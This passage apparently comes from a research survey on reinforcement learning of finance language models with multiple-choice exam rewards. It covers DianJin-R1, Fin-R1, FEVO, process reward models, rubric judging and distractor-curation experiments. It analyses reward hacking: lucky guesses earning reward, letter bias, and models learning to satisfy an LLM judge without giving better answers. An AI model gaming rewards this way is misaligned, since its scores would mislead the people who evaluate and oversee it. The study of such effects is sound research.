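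Only the gain on CFLUE, the source of the reward questions, is clearly larger than sampling error. The gains on compliance, mathematics and science are small relative to their margins of error and could easily be due to chance.

The fall on FinQA, about 29 of 1,147 questions, is harder to judge. Because both versions of the model answered the same questions, the margin of error is probably narrower than ±3.3 points. The fall would be statistically significant if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 225 questions, but the paper reports only totals. Zhu and colleagues suspect that language is the cause, since all the reinforcement-learning questions were in Chinese and FinQA is in English. The format could also be responsible, since FinQA has no answer options. But the score did not fall on MATH-500, which is also in English and has no options.

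After reinforcement learning, the model answered 187 more CFLUE questions correctly. If all the questions had four options, its score corrected for guessing would rise from 67% to 74%.

A constant rate of lucky guesses cannot produce such a gain. For the score to rise, the model must either solve more questions or do better on those it cannot solve. To produce the whole gain without solving more questions, it would have to raise its success rate on unsolved questions from 25% to 40%. Ruling out one of three distractors gives 33% and ruling out two gives 50%, so the model would have to rule out between one and two on a typical unsolved question. That would be a large improvement in elimination, but a smaller one could account for part of the gain.

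Memorising answer letters would not help a model on new questions, so it can explain the gain only where the test set contains near copies of training questions.

The supervised stage had broader effects, improving results on tasks that were not exams. When Zhu and colleagues trained the 7B model only on worked solutions to CFLUE exam questions, its score rose from 69.37% to 75.09% on CFLUE, from 66.70% to 71.65% on FinQA and from 55.0% to 70.5% on compliance. The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven, because the supervised stage had almost eight times as many examples and started from a weaker model. For the 32B model, the paper gives only the total gain from both stages, from 77.95% to 86.74% on CFLUE.

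### Fin-R1

Fin-R1 starts from the same 7B Qwen model as DianJin-R1, but exam questions are only part of its training data. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, assembled 60,091 examples from ten sources. Three of these consist of multiple-choice or true-false questions:

- FinanceIQ, with 2,596 examples
- Ant-Finance, a set of questions about financial business, with 1,548
- FinanceQT, a small set about trading code, with 152

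Another 179 are calculation questions from postgraduate entrance exams at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics.

The largest source is FinCorpus, with 29,288 examples, almost half of the total. Liu and colleagues describe it only as a corpus, but their method needs questions with known answers, so many of these examples probably come from its exam file. Depending on how many do, exam and option questions make up between 7% and 56% of the data.

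DeepSeek-R1 generated the worked solutions for Fin-R1's supervised stage, and another model removed those with wrong answers or weak reasoning. Reinforcement learning then used only questions with a definite answer, including some that the supervised stage had dropped because the generated solution did not match the answer key. Fin-R1 was therefore also trained on questions whose answer keys were more likely to be wrong, although these were mixed with easier questions.

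The reward again consists of one point for format and one for accuracy. A language model, Qwen2.5-Max, rather than a script decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. *Efficient Post-Training for Industry-Specialized Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Cai, Liu and colleagues) describes this kind of grading as the most common approach in finance. Grading by meaning helps with numerical answers, where 0.98 and 98% should both count. On a multiple-choice question it is equivalent to comparing letters, and a lucky guess still earns the full reward.

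Liu and colleagues tested four versions of the model, using up to 1,000 questions from most of the benchmarks:

| Version | FinQA | ConvFinQA | Ant-Finance | TFNS | Finance-Instruct-500k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 62.1 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 70.9 | 57.6 |
| Supervised stage only | 73.0 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
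| Both stages (Fin-R1) | 76.0 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 62.9 |

Ant-Finance is the only one of these tests made up of multiple-choice and true-false questions. ConvFinQA asks for calculations over several turns of conversation, TFNS asks whether a tweet about markets is positive, negative or neutral, and Finance-Instruct-500k is a broad set of written questions. Ant-Finance is also the only test on which the finished model does worse than the untrained one, even though the training data included Ant-Finance questions. The score fell from 85 to 81. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.3 points, so the fall is probably real.

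Training on exam questions did not always make the model better at picking options, and the effect depended on the starting point. Reinforcement learning raised the Ant-Finance score by five points when applied after the supervised stage, but lowered it by 13 points when applied directly to the untrained model. The last two rows of the table, read alone, would suggest a clear improvement on multiple-choice questions.

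Liu and colleagues also show how an answer-only reward can affect reasoning. They asked for the price-earnings ratio of a company with earnings of 4 yuan per share and a share price of 40 yuan. The version trained only by reinforcement learning produced a jumble of words, including "apple banana", and ended with the wrong ratio. They attribute this incoherence to a reward that does not assess the reasoning. The version with only supervised training correctly calculated the ratio as 10 but gave 100 as its final answer. Reinforcement learning can help correct this second kind of error because it penalises a wrong final answer even when the calculation is sound.

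*RealFin* (2026) credits reinforcement learning for Fin-R1's 83.65% on a set of CFA questions, but Fin-R1 was trained in two stages, and a score for the finished model cannot show how much each stage contributed.

### Later experiments with the reward

Two later papers varied the reward itself. In the first, *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) from the DianJin team tried to make the reward depend on the reasoning as well as the chosen letter. They trained a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, on 3,000 solutions to CFLUE questions. They kept only questions that a small model answered correctly with reasoning and incorrectly without it, which should exclude many questions with obvious answers.

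To label each step as good or bad, they combined three scores:

- how often eight continuations from that step reached the right answer
- how another language model rated the step's logic
- whether the step was correct and agreed with facts taken from the professional explanations

They also labelled each solution as a whole. It received a positive label if

$$r_{\text{answer}} + 1.5\,r_{\text{coverage}} > 1.25$$

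where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the share of relevant financial concepts that the solution mentions. A right answer passes if it mentions slightly more than a sixth of the concepts, so a lucky guess with some relevant vocabulary can still get a positive label. A wrong answer passes if it mentions more than five sixths of them.

With GRPO, the combined reward brought an untrained Qwen2.5-7B to 70.5% on CFLUE, 3.3 points higher than a reward for matching the option only. The two rewards did about equally well for the first 60 training steps and diverged only in the last 40. A process reward model trained on mathematics did worse than either. The comparison suggests that checking the reasoning steps raises exam scores. It doesn't establish that the reasoning became sounder, because the test counted only matching options.

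In *Unlocking Data Value in Finance*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking the answer. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on a pool of financial data that includes the DianJin-R1 examples. For several of their reinforcement-learning runs, they kept only questions whose reference answer is a single token. Option letters fit this rule, but so do sentiment labels and other short answers, so these runs did not use only exam questions.

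The table gives their results on two exam benchmarks, FinEval and FinanceIQ, and on two other tests. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Finova, which covers complex reasoning, compliance and planning tasks for financial assistants.

| Version | FinEval | FinanceIQ | Finova | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 72.5 | 44.9 | 72.2 |
| Untrained model, then one-token answers with rule-based matching | 81.5 | 72.1 | 20.5 | 71.3 |
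| Supervised stage only | 76.0 | 72.1 | 47.8 | 69.8 |
| Supervised, then one-token answers with rule-based matching | 79.0 | 75.8 | 46.7 | 72.1 |
| Supervised, then one-token answers checked by a model | 77.3 | 74.5 | 56.5 | 75.0 |
| Supervised, then answers of up to 16 tokens checked by a model | 77.0 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 73.3 |
| Supervised, then answers of up to 128 tokens checked by a model | 74.7 | 74.0 | 45.9 | 73.5 |

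Reinforcement learning with rule-based matching, applied directly to the untrained model, raised the FinEval score by almost four points but cut the Finova score by more than half. Testing on FinEval alone would have missed that drop. Cao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a good supervised stage first, and after such a stage the Finova score did not fall in this way.

The method of checking answers also affected the scores. Among the four runs that started from the supervised model, rule-based matching gave the highest scores on both exams, the lowest on FinQA and the second lowest on Finova. Using a model to check answers instead, on a similarly sized set of one-token answers, raised the Finova score by almost ten points and slightly lowered both exam scores. This may be because rule-based matching teaches the model a narrow way of stating answers that suits exams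 but few other tasks. However, the exam differences are only one or two points and might not recur in a second training run.

Cao and colleagues also gave half credit to wrong answers in the correct format, to provide a signal early in training. Once every rollout in a group has the correct format, GRPO's normalisation cancels the half credit, just as it cancels negative marking.

Some developers attribute their exam scores to training stages other than reinforcement learning. *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) attributes its 70-billion-parameter model's score of 89.59 on FinanceIQ to further training on financial text and to supervised examples. It credits reinforcement learning with the result on FinQA, where the model scores 77.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 65.5. The two models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence for either claim.

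### Comparisons missing from the reports

None of these ablations includes a run with random rewards. For DianJin-R1, such a run would train a second copy of the model on the same 4,096 questions, with the same format reward and number of steps, but award the accuracy point at random. Any gain in that copy could not come from the answer key. Researchers disagree about whether random rewards raise mathematics scores, so the gain on CFLUE might not be zero.

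A second useful control would be supervised training on the same 4,096 answers. The reinforcement-learning stage gave DianJin-R1 both new questions from the bank and a new training method, and the ablation does not separate their effects. When Cai and colleagues used supervised training on FinQA answers without any reasoning, a small Qwen model's score rose from 71.05% to 72.71%, a change within sampling error.

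The reports also don't include a test of the same exam knowledge without answer options. FinQA and MATH-500 questions have no options, but they cover company reports and mathematics rather than the rules and definitions in CFLUE. The DianJin team could have run such a test, because it had already used GPT-4o to convert thousands of training questions to open-ended form and to grade written answers on FinQA. If the 4.84-point gain had remained on a similarly converted test set, better elimination could not have explained it.

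The reports also don't separate better answers from better formatting. In DianJin-R1's supervised stage, the target answers to multiple-choice questions averaged 96 tokens because they included a summary of the reasoning. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the text between the answer tags had to match a reference of about two tokens. The model may have had to learn to give only the letters before it could reliably earn the accuracy reward. If the script that marked the CFLUE test had trouble finding letters inside longer answers, some of the 187 extra correct answers could come from the change in format.

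How a model is prompted and marked can change its score by far more than 4.84 points. The DianJin-R1 paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before further training, scores 69.37% on the CFLUE test set, while *Fin-PRM*, from the same team, reports 45.3% for the same model. Neither paper explains the difference, but the prompt or the method of extracting answers is a likely cause. In *Fin-PRM*, GRPO with a reward for matching the correct option raised the score to about 67.2%, which is 22 points above that paper's baseline but two points below the one in the DianJin-R1 paper.

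## Finance models trained without the options

During reinforcement learning, DianJin-R1 received its accuracy reward for choosing the correct option letter. Other developers decided that answer options make such a reward unreliable. Some dropped multiple-choice questions or rewrote them without options, and others made the reward depend on more than the final choice.

### Early examples outside finance

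Developers of general reasoning models took this step before the finance teams did. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that it left multiple-choice, true-false and proof questions out of its reinforcement-learning data because a model can get them right through wrong reasoning. The team also had a model guess the answer to each remaining question up to eight times without reasoning, and removed the question if any guess was right. This screen would remove almost any multiple-choice question, since eight guesses usually include the correct letter.

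In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) made open-ended questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, by deleting the options. They discarded questions that make no sense without a list, such as one asking which of the following ways people can file taxes. They also discarded open-ended questions with answers longer than ten words, because a simple rule cannot check those reliably.

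Training on open-ended questions alone gave results 1.21% better than training on a mixture of formats, a small difference for an average over seven benchmarks, one of which has only about 40 questions. In another experiment, Akter and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset at a time. Training on multiple-choice questions from MMLU lowered its MMLU score from 74.2% to 69.8%, and its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test without options, from 48.3% to 22.0%. But training on newly generated multiple-choice questions slightly raised the average, so the format alone cannot explain the drops.

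### How FEVO converts exam questions

*FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), from a team based largely at Baidu, is the main example in finance. The team describes guessing on multiple-choice questions as reward hacking. They had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite exam questions in open-ended form before using them in reinforcement learning.

Their printed example is an accounting question about a company that sells goods on credit in October 2018 for 1 million yuan plus 13% value-added tax, and later sets aside 10% of the debt in case the buyer doesn't pay. The buyer returns everything in March 2019, before the company approves its 2018 accounts. The original question asks which of four statements about the corrected accounts are right. The first statement is that receivables fall by 1.017 million yuan.

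The converted question asks for the amount by which receivables fall, which the model has almost no chance of guessing blindly. It has to work out that the buyer owed 1.13 million yuan, that the company had already written this down by 113,000, and that the difference is 1.017 million.

The other three statements give amounts for taxes payable, operating profit and net profit, so one exam question can supply several training questions. All four amounts are correct, which makes this question unusually easy to split. When an option is wrong, the answer key shows only that its figure is wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 would have to calculate the right one.

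Splitting works less well when the options are not numbers. The accountancy question about share-based payments asks which of four transactions belong to a category. The obvious split is to ask about each transaction separately, but each question then has a yes-or-no answer, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 9% to 50%. Pang and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by leaving a number blank. They label the converted datasets "fill-in-blanks" but do not report how many of the questions have yes-or-no answers.

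A combination of rules and language models then filtered the rewritten questions by four criteria:

- clarity: the question makes a single request that readers can interpret in only one way
- verifiability: a checker can easily compare a response with the reference answer
- solvability: the question has a correct solution, which faulty source material or a bad rewrite can prevent
- completeness: the question contains all the facts of the case, although it may rely on general knowledge such as the content of a law

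A rewrite can easily lose information. In the printed example, the new version leaves out the date the company approved its 2018 accounts. The return affects those accounts only if it happened before approval, so a solver has to infer the order of events from the wording of the question.

Pang and colleagues report a final set of 32,000 questions, but the sources in their table add up to about 29,200. The table lists about 23,000 converted questions from Du Xiaoman, the company behind FinanceIQ, 2,000 converted from CFLUE, 215 from accountancy exams, and 4,000 mathematics problems.

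### The FEVO reward

A response earns 2.0 if both its answer and its format are correct, and −1.5 if only the format is correct. If the format is wrong, it earns −2.0 and the program doesn't check the answer. Rules do most of the checking, but a language model rechecks long answers that the rules reject. This second check can accept a correct answer with unusual wording, but it can also accept a wrong one. A separate penalty of 0.5 discourages responses that mix Chinese and English.

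The negative marks do not discourage guessing, because "I don't know" is penalised the same 1.5 as any other wrong answer. Guessing brings less reward only because a guess is so unlikely to be right without options.

The training algorithm is a version of VAPO, which uses the second network that GRPO omits. The model produced 16 rollouts per question, and Pang and colleagues excluded a question from an update if all 16 were right or all were wrong. This filter removes questions beyond the model's ability much more reliably when there are no options. If the model could only guess, 99% of four-option questions would get at least one right answer and pass the filter, compared with 15% of open-ended questions with a 1% chance of a lucky answer.

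They also let questions that the model had always failed make up at most 10% of each batch of rollouts, because a higher limit made the results worse. The DianJin team, in contrast, apparently chose its reinforcement-learning questions from those DeepSeek-R1 had repeatedly failed.

### Exam scores after training without options

FEVO's final model, FEVO-R32B, had further training on financial text and then a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The supervised stage used multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o removed solutions that reached the right answer by a fluke. A second model, FEVO-R32B-0, is more useful for judging the effect of conversion because Pang and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct using reinforcement learning alone, so its rewards came only from questions without options.

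The table compares the two, with margins of error calculated in the same way as for DianJin-R1.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | FEVO-R32B-0 | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFLUE | 3,864 | 77.95% | 82.58% | +4.63 | ±1.8 |
| FinanceIQ | 7,173 | 77.67% | 78.17% | +0.50 | ±1.4 |
| Fin-Eva | 3,584 | 74.70% | 85.10% | +10.40 | ±1.8 |
| Fin CPA | 215 | 51.20% | 63.04% | +11.84 | ±9.3 |
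| Fin CCR | 602 | 77.24% | 78.70% | +1.46 | ±4.7 |
| OpenFinData | 650 | 80.00% | 82.45% | +2.45 | ±4.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 81.00% | 74.76% | −6.24 | ±5.1 |

The first three rows are multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores rose clearly on CFLUE and on Fin-Eva, a collection of finance questions from Ant Group, but hardly at all on FinanceIQ. The model saw no options during this training, so the reward could not have taught it to rule out weak distractors or favour certain letters. A model can therefore gain almost five points on CFLUE without being rewarded for picking options. DianJin-R1's 7B model gained about as much from letter rewards, though not necessarily in the same way.

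FEVO-R32B-0 may have learned new facts from the reference answers or become better at applying what it already knew. Its responses grew longer during training, and longer reasoning can improve elimination as well as calculation. The earlier training data for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct probably included many multiple-choice questions, so FEVO-R32B-0 could have used exam skills from that training more carefully.

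Some of the gain could also come from how Pang and colleagues obtained the scores. Their CFLUE baseline of 77.95% matches the one in the DianJin-R1 paper to two decimal places. They may have copied it, in which case the two CFLUE scores in the table come from different test set-ups. Different set-ups probably also explain the conflicting baselines in the DianJin team's own two papers.

CFLUE is also used for both training and testing. Pang and colleagues state that the converted CFLUE questions don't overlap with their supervised data, but they don't say the same of the test set. The overlap may be complete for Fin CPA, an in-house accountancy set, because the paper lists 215 questions under that name in both the training data and the benchmarks.

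Comparing the final model with its supervised version avoids the problem of a copied baseline. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores from 78.1% to 85.2% on CFLUE, from 77.7% to 86.1% on FinanceIQ and from 82.9% to 85.7% on Fin-Eva. Its MATH-500 score also rose, from 84.0% to 88.6%, so training on converted questions does not inevitably cause the fall shown in the table. Cao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning harmed other skills more when they skipped the supervised stage.

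Neither comparison isolates the effect of removing the options, because Pang and colleagues did not train a second model on the same questions with the options kept and everything else unchanged. Other researchers have made that comparison outside finance.

The FEVO paper also compares how the two models reason. FEVO-R32B-0 still discussed every option in detail before deciding, while the final model more often questioned its own reasoning. In the paper's example, the models have to say which of four changes in a company's net assets can never later pass through profit or loss. FEVO-R32B-0 chose C and D, while the final model also chose A, a change in the value of a company's debt caused by its own credit risk. FEVO-R32B-0 had the accounting rule for option A wrong.

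Discussing every option makes sense for this question because each one is separately right or wrong, so the example shows a gap in the model's knowledge more than a test-taking habit.

### What conversion loses

The three-year bond question from earlier is easy to convert. Without the options, the answer is a price, and a script can accept anything close enough to 97.33. The CFLUE question about copyright registration is harder. Its correct option describes registration as preliminary evidence, but someone asked to explain the effect of registration might mention a public record or the burden of proof instead. A checker would then have to decide whether that answer is also correct.

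Other questions depend entirely on their options. If an exam asks which of three portfolios is most suitable for a retired client, the best of the three may be worse than an unlisted one. Removing the list therefore changes the question, but moving the portfolios into the question text restores the options.

Developers can avoid many of these problems by keeping only questions with short answers. Akter and colleagues allowed answers of up to ten words, and Pang and colleagues kept CFLUE conversions only if the answer was shorter than 15 units, presumably characters or tokens. Such limits favour calculations and definitions over questions that call for judgement. A model trained on the remaining questions may improve mainly on those kinds of question, even if the original question bank covered the whole syllabus.

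Checking free-text answers also introduces new errors. If a language model does the checking and tends to accept vague or long answers, the model in training can learn to write that way. Converting the questions to free text therefore reduces random reward errors but may add errors that the model learns to cause, which are more harmful.

A correct open-ended answer does not guarantee sound reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on science benchmarks, conjectures that rewarding the final answer encourages models to guess a solution and then check whether it fits. Such a reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by searching. The paper does not test this conjecture with a training experiment, but it suggests penalising poor methods as well as wrong answers.

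Trial and error is sometimes the proper method in finance. Most bonds have no simple formula for calculating yield from price, so analysts usually try different yields until the discounted payments add up to the price. A reward that penalised every search of this kind would discourage normal practice.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the letter

Du Xiaoman used a process reward model for its XuanYuan-FinX1-Preview model, together with a reward model for final answers, according to Pang and colleagues. The most detailed published example for finance exams is *Fin-PRM*, from the DianJin team. When Zhu and colleagues used it in GRPO, the reward for a rollout was

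$$r = (1-\delta)\,r_{\text{answer}} + \delta\,\hat{R}$$

The first term contains the usual accuracy reward. In the second, *R̂* is the average score of the steps plus a score for the solution as a whole, and δ sets how much the reasoning counts.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and the step and whole-solution scores each run from 0 to 1. On the bond question, the reasoning might score 1.8 for a correct calculation, 0.5 for a vague lucky guess and 1.2 for a correct calculation followed by the wrong letter. The total rewards are then 1.40, 0.75 and 0.60. The calculation with the right letter now earns much more than the lucky guess, but the guess still earns more than the calculation with the wrong letter. Raising δ to 0.7 reverses that order, with rewards of 0.65 for the guess and 0.84 for the calculation with the wrong letter.

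Unlike a letter-only reward, this one can also provide a training signal when every rollout chooses the right letter. The better-reasoned rollouts then get a positive advantage if the process reward model scores them higher.

Zhu and colleagues tested this ability in two experiments without reinforcement learning. In the first, a 7B Qwen model generated 16 solutions to each of 1,000 CFLUE test questions, and Fin-PRM picked the best. Its picks were correct over five percentage points more often than the majority vote. A process reward model for mathematics eventually did worse than the majority vote as the number of solutions grew.

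In the second experiment, they used 1,000 selected solutions to CFLUE training questions as supervised examples for the same Qwen model:

| How they selected the solutions | CFLUE score after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 45.3% |
| At random | 43.8% |
| Mathematics reward model, 7B | 56.5% |
| Mathematics reward model, 72B | 57.1% |
| Fin-PRM | 58.2% |

Selecting by the quality of the reasoning helped greatly, but most of the benefit did not require a finance reward model. That model's 1.1-point lead over the larger mathematics model is within sampling error. Both experiments measured success by matching answer letters, so they cannot show how often flawed arguments received high scores.

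With the combined reward in GRPO, the model also scored 62.8% on FinQA, which has no answer options. Zhu and colleagues do not give a separate FinQA score for the letter-only reward. In the DianJin-R1 paper, the same Qwen model scored 66.7% on FinQA before any further training, so the 62.8% score is weak evidence of improvement beyond exams.

### Grading financial advice with a rubric

Some financial tasks have no answer key. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Intuit, the accounting-software company, to advise small businesses. The model reads a summary of a business's finances, recommends one action to raise gross profit, and gives its reasoning and the expected effect.

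Claude Opus 4.5 grades each recommendation on eleven yes-or-no criteria. One is a safety check, and a recommendation that would seriously harm the business scores zero on the rubric. The other ten include whether the advice cites a concrete number, names a specific supplier or account, mentions the main risk and targets something that could materially change gross profit. The reward is the share of these ten that the advice meets, minus up to 0.2 for overlong reasoning. Output that a program cannot read gets a reward of −0.5.

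This design follows earlier work outside finance. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a model answers questions without seeing the source document, while the judge has both the document and a rubric. Developers of exam models could likewise give the professional explanations in CFLUE to the judge but not to the model.

A model graded with a rubric can't guess a letter, but it can learn to include numbers, names and risks without giving better advice. Ben Shoham and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't use the judge. A separate language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 common business actions. The researchers used past company records to estimate how each action affected later growth in gross profit, adjusting for differences between businesses that took the action and those that did something else. They scored each recommendation by the average estimated effect of its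 action for similar businesses.

| Model | Rubric score (out of 10) | Estimated effect on gross-profit growth | Recommendations with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B after GRPO | 9.51 | +0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | +0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | +0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | +0.0028 | 32.0% |
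| Qwen3.5-27B before GRPO | 8.46 | +0.0170 | 19.4% |

The trained model came first on both the rubric and estimated effect, and its estimated effect was 34% higher than before training. That makes it less likely that the model learned only to write answers the judge scores highly. But meeting the rubric and recommending a profitable action are clearly different skills. The untrained model came last on the rubric and second on estimated effect, while Claude Opus 4.5, which served as judge, gave its own advice a fairly high score even though that advice had the worst estimated effect.

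The estimates come from past records, so an unmeasured difference between businesses could make an action look better than it is. The test leaves out recommendations that match none of the 60 actions, and it ignores details within an action, such as the size of a price increase. The reported margins of error cover variation between five runs of each model but not errors in the estimated effects. If the estimate for one action is too high, every model that often recommends it will look better than it should.

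## Training experiments that vary the wrong options

The reports on DianJin-R1 and FEVO do not isolate the effect of the options. Doing so requires training copies of one model on the same questions and changing only the list of answers. Several teams have done this with general, medical, legal and mathematical questions, but apparently nobody has done it with finance exams. The most detailed experiments come from Guo and colleagues, who also proposed the formula for spurious rewards.

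### The number of options

Guo and colleagues started with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional subjects in which most questions have ten options. They used 8,004 ten-option questions for training and 1,413 for testing. They made versions of each question with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the correct answer and drawing distractors at random. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on each version with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question, and tested every trained model on every version.

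| Options in training | Llama, two-option test | Llama, ten-option test | Qwen, two-option test | Qwen, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27% | 52.44% | 77.61% | 46.66% |
| 4 | 79.95% | 56.19% | 72.15% | 48.57% |
| 6 | 79.57% | 57.87% | 71.17% | 49.68% |
| 8 | 76.76% | 58.17% | 67.68% | 48.37% |
| 10 | 76.98% | 58.61% | 68.68% | 50.07% |

Scores were generally highest when training and testing used the same number of options. This was true on all five tests for Llama and on three for Qwen. Training with more options than the test had usually lowered scores less than training with fewer.

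With 1,413 questions, a difference of less than about 3.7 points on the ten-option test could be sampling error. Llama's 6.2-point advantage from ten-option training exceeds this, and Qwen's 3.4-point advantage is borderline. Qwen's 8.9-point loss on the two-option test is far too large to be sampling error.

These results are awkward for anyone who reads an exam score as a measure of knowledge. The two-option and ten-option tests contain the same questions, so a model that had simply learned more should do better on both. A further run with the larger Qwen2.5-14B makes the point more clearly, because it includes the untrained model:

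| Qwen2.5-14B | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.88% | 62.63% |
| Trained with two options | 86.13% | 62.92% |
| Trained with ten options | 83.79% | 67.94% |

If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, learning the answers to another 1% of the questions adds 0.5 points to its score on a two-option test and 0.9 points on a ten-option test. The gain of 4.25 points after two-option training would mean that the model had learned another 8.5% of the answers, so its ten-option score should have risen by almost eight points, but it rose by 0.3. The results after ten-option training fit the assumption much better. The expected rise on the two-option test was about three points and the actual rise was 1.9, a difference well within sampling error.

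Part of the explanation is a bias towards certain letters. Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J and recorded which letters the two smaller models chose. After two-option training, both models chose A and B too often. After ten-option training, their choices were almost even. This bias lowers scores on a ten-option test, so those scores may understate what the models learned from two-option training.

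Extra options helped even when a model wrote them. When each model wrote eight more distractors for the two-option training questions, scores on the ten-option test rose from 52.44% to 56.12% for Llama and from 46.66% to 50.71% for Qwen. Distractors from much larger models worked no better, which suggests that the benefit came from matching the test format rather than from a stronger model's knowledge. Qwen did as well with the added options as with the original ten, but Llama scored 2.5 points lower with the added options.

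### How tempting the distractors are

In the next experiment, every training question had two options, and only the choice of distractor varied. Guo and colleagues had a model answer the ten-option version of each question eight times, and defined a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. If the model was wrong five times and chose the same distractor three of those times, that distractor's strength is 0.6. The model cannot choose all nine distractors in eight answers, so the weakest distractor is always one it never chose.

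The table gives ten-option test scores after training on two-option questions, with each model's own answers used to measure strength.

| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

The weakest distractors clearly harmed training, especially for Qwen. The strongest were hardly better than random ones, and the differences of 0.8 and 0.3 points are well within sampling error. Removing implausible distractors from an existing question bank therefore looks more urgent than searching for the most tempting ones.

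The training curves suggest why weak distractors are harmful. When the distractors were weak, the share of questions that the model got right in every rollout rose quickly, and GRPO learns nothing from such questions. Responses also became shorter, as one would expect if the model could dismiss the distractor without working through the question. With strong distractors, or with all ten options, the questions stayed difficult and responses were longer.

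Guo and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much the number of options matters, and that distractor quality matters more. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. Llama's score improved by 6.2 points when the number of options rose from two random ones to ten, and by 3.9 points when the weakest distractor was replaced with the strongest. The two factors also overlap, because a ten-option question always includes the strongest distractor, while a random two-option version includes it only one time in nine.

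### Measured spurious rewards

Test scores don't measure how often flawed reasoning earned a reward, so Guo and colleagues also examined individual responses from both models. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to assess whether the answer and the reasoning were correct, and people then checked its assessments.

| Change to the options | Annotated response pairs | Spurious rewards before | Spurious rewards after |
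|---|---|---|---|
| From two options to ten (MMLU-Pro) | 400 | 24.1% | 9.5% |
| Improved distractors (MedQA, a set of medical exam questions) | 200 | 26.0% | 11.0% |

Both reductions are much larger than the sampling error. If every flawed response had been a blind guess, the success rate of those responses would have fallen from 50% with two options to 10% with ten, and the rate of spurious rewards from 24.1% to about 5%. The measured rate was 9.5%, which suggests that some flawed responses still reached the right option by elimination or partial knowledge, although the share of flawed responses may also have changed.

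The second row gives better evidence about elimination. The MedQA questions had four options before and after the change, so the chance of a correct blind guess stayed the same. The drop must therefore come from fewer successful eliminations or from better reasoning.

### Iterative Distractor Curation

The improved distractors in that comparison came from Iterative Distractor Curation, which keeps the question and correct answer but replaces distractors that don't mislead the model in training. For a four-option question, it works as follows.

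1. The model in training answers the question several times, giving only a letter. The method keeps each distractor that attracted at least one wrong answer.
2. A second model writes new distractors for the empty places. A checking step rejects any that mean the same as the correct answer.
3. The model in training answers the new version. New distractors that attract at least one wrong answer stay, and the others go.
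4. Once all three places are filled, the second model writes a challenger to the weakest distractor. The challenger takes its place only if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
5. After seven rounds, the method picks the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the model got right least often. Original distractors fill any places that are still empty.

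The checking step is necessary because a very tempting distractor may be correct, and without the check the reward would penalise the model for choosing it. In 35,000 rounds on 5,000 medical questions, the second model wrote 652 distractors, affecting 222 questions, that were equivalent to the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer was vitamin B1.

The paper's worked example is a question about a heart murmur that the model originally got right every time. The paper lists the same options for the original and final versions, probably by mistake, so readers can't compare the old distractors with the new.

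All seven rounds took about an hour and a half on eight H200 processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the reinforcement learning. Writing the distractors did not require a stronger model. When Qwen and Llama wrote their own, their average scores after training were 42.39% and 52.49%, very close to the results when a 32-billion-parameter model wrote them.

### Curated options compared with no options

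Guo and colleagues then compared curated options with converting the questions to open-ended form, as FEVO does in finance. They trained on MedQA questions and tested on five medical benchmarks. The first of three conversion methods deleted the options from every question. The second, which follows Akter and colleagues, dropped questions that make no sense without their options and then deleted the options from the rest. The third used a language model to rewrite each question as a short-answer or fill-in-the-blank item.

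| Training questions | Qwen2-7B, average of five tests | Llama-3.1-8B, average of five tests | Qwen2-7B, PubMedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.39% | 48.63% | 69.5% | 78.0% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Options deleted | 40.83% | 50.46% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| Unsuitable questions dropped, then options deleted | 40.89% | 50.91% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
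| Rewritten by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Curated options | 42.62% | 51.90% | 74.0% | 77.6% |

Conversion did not help Qwen compared with the original options, but it raised Llama's average by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Curated options gave both models their highest averages, 1.7 points above the original options for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama.

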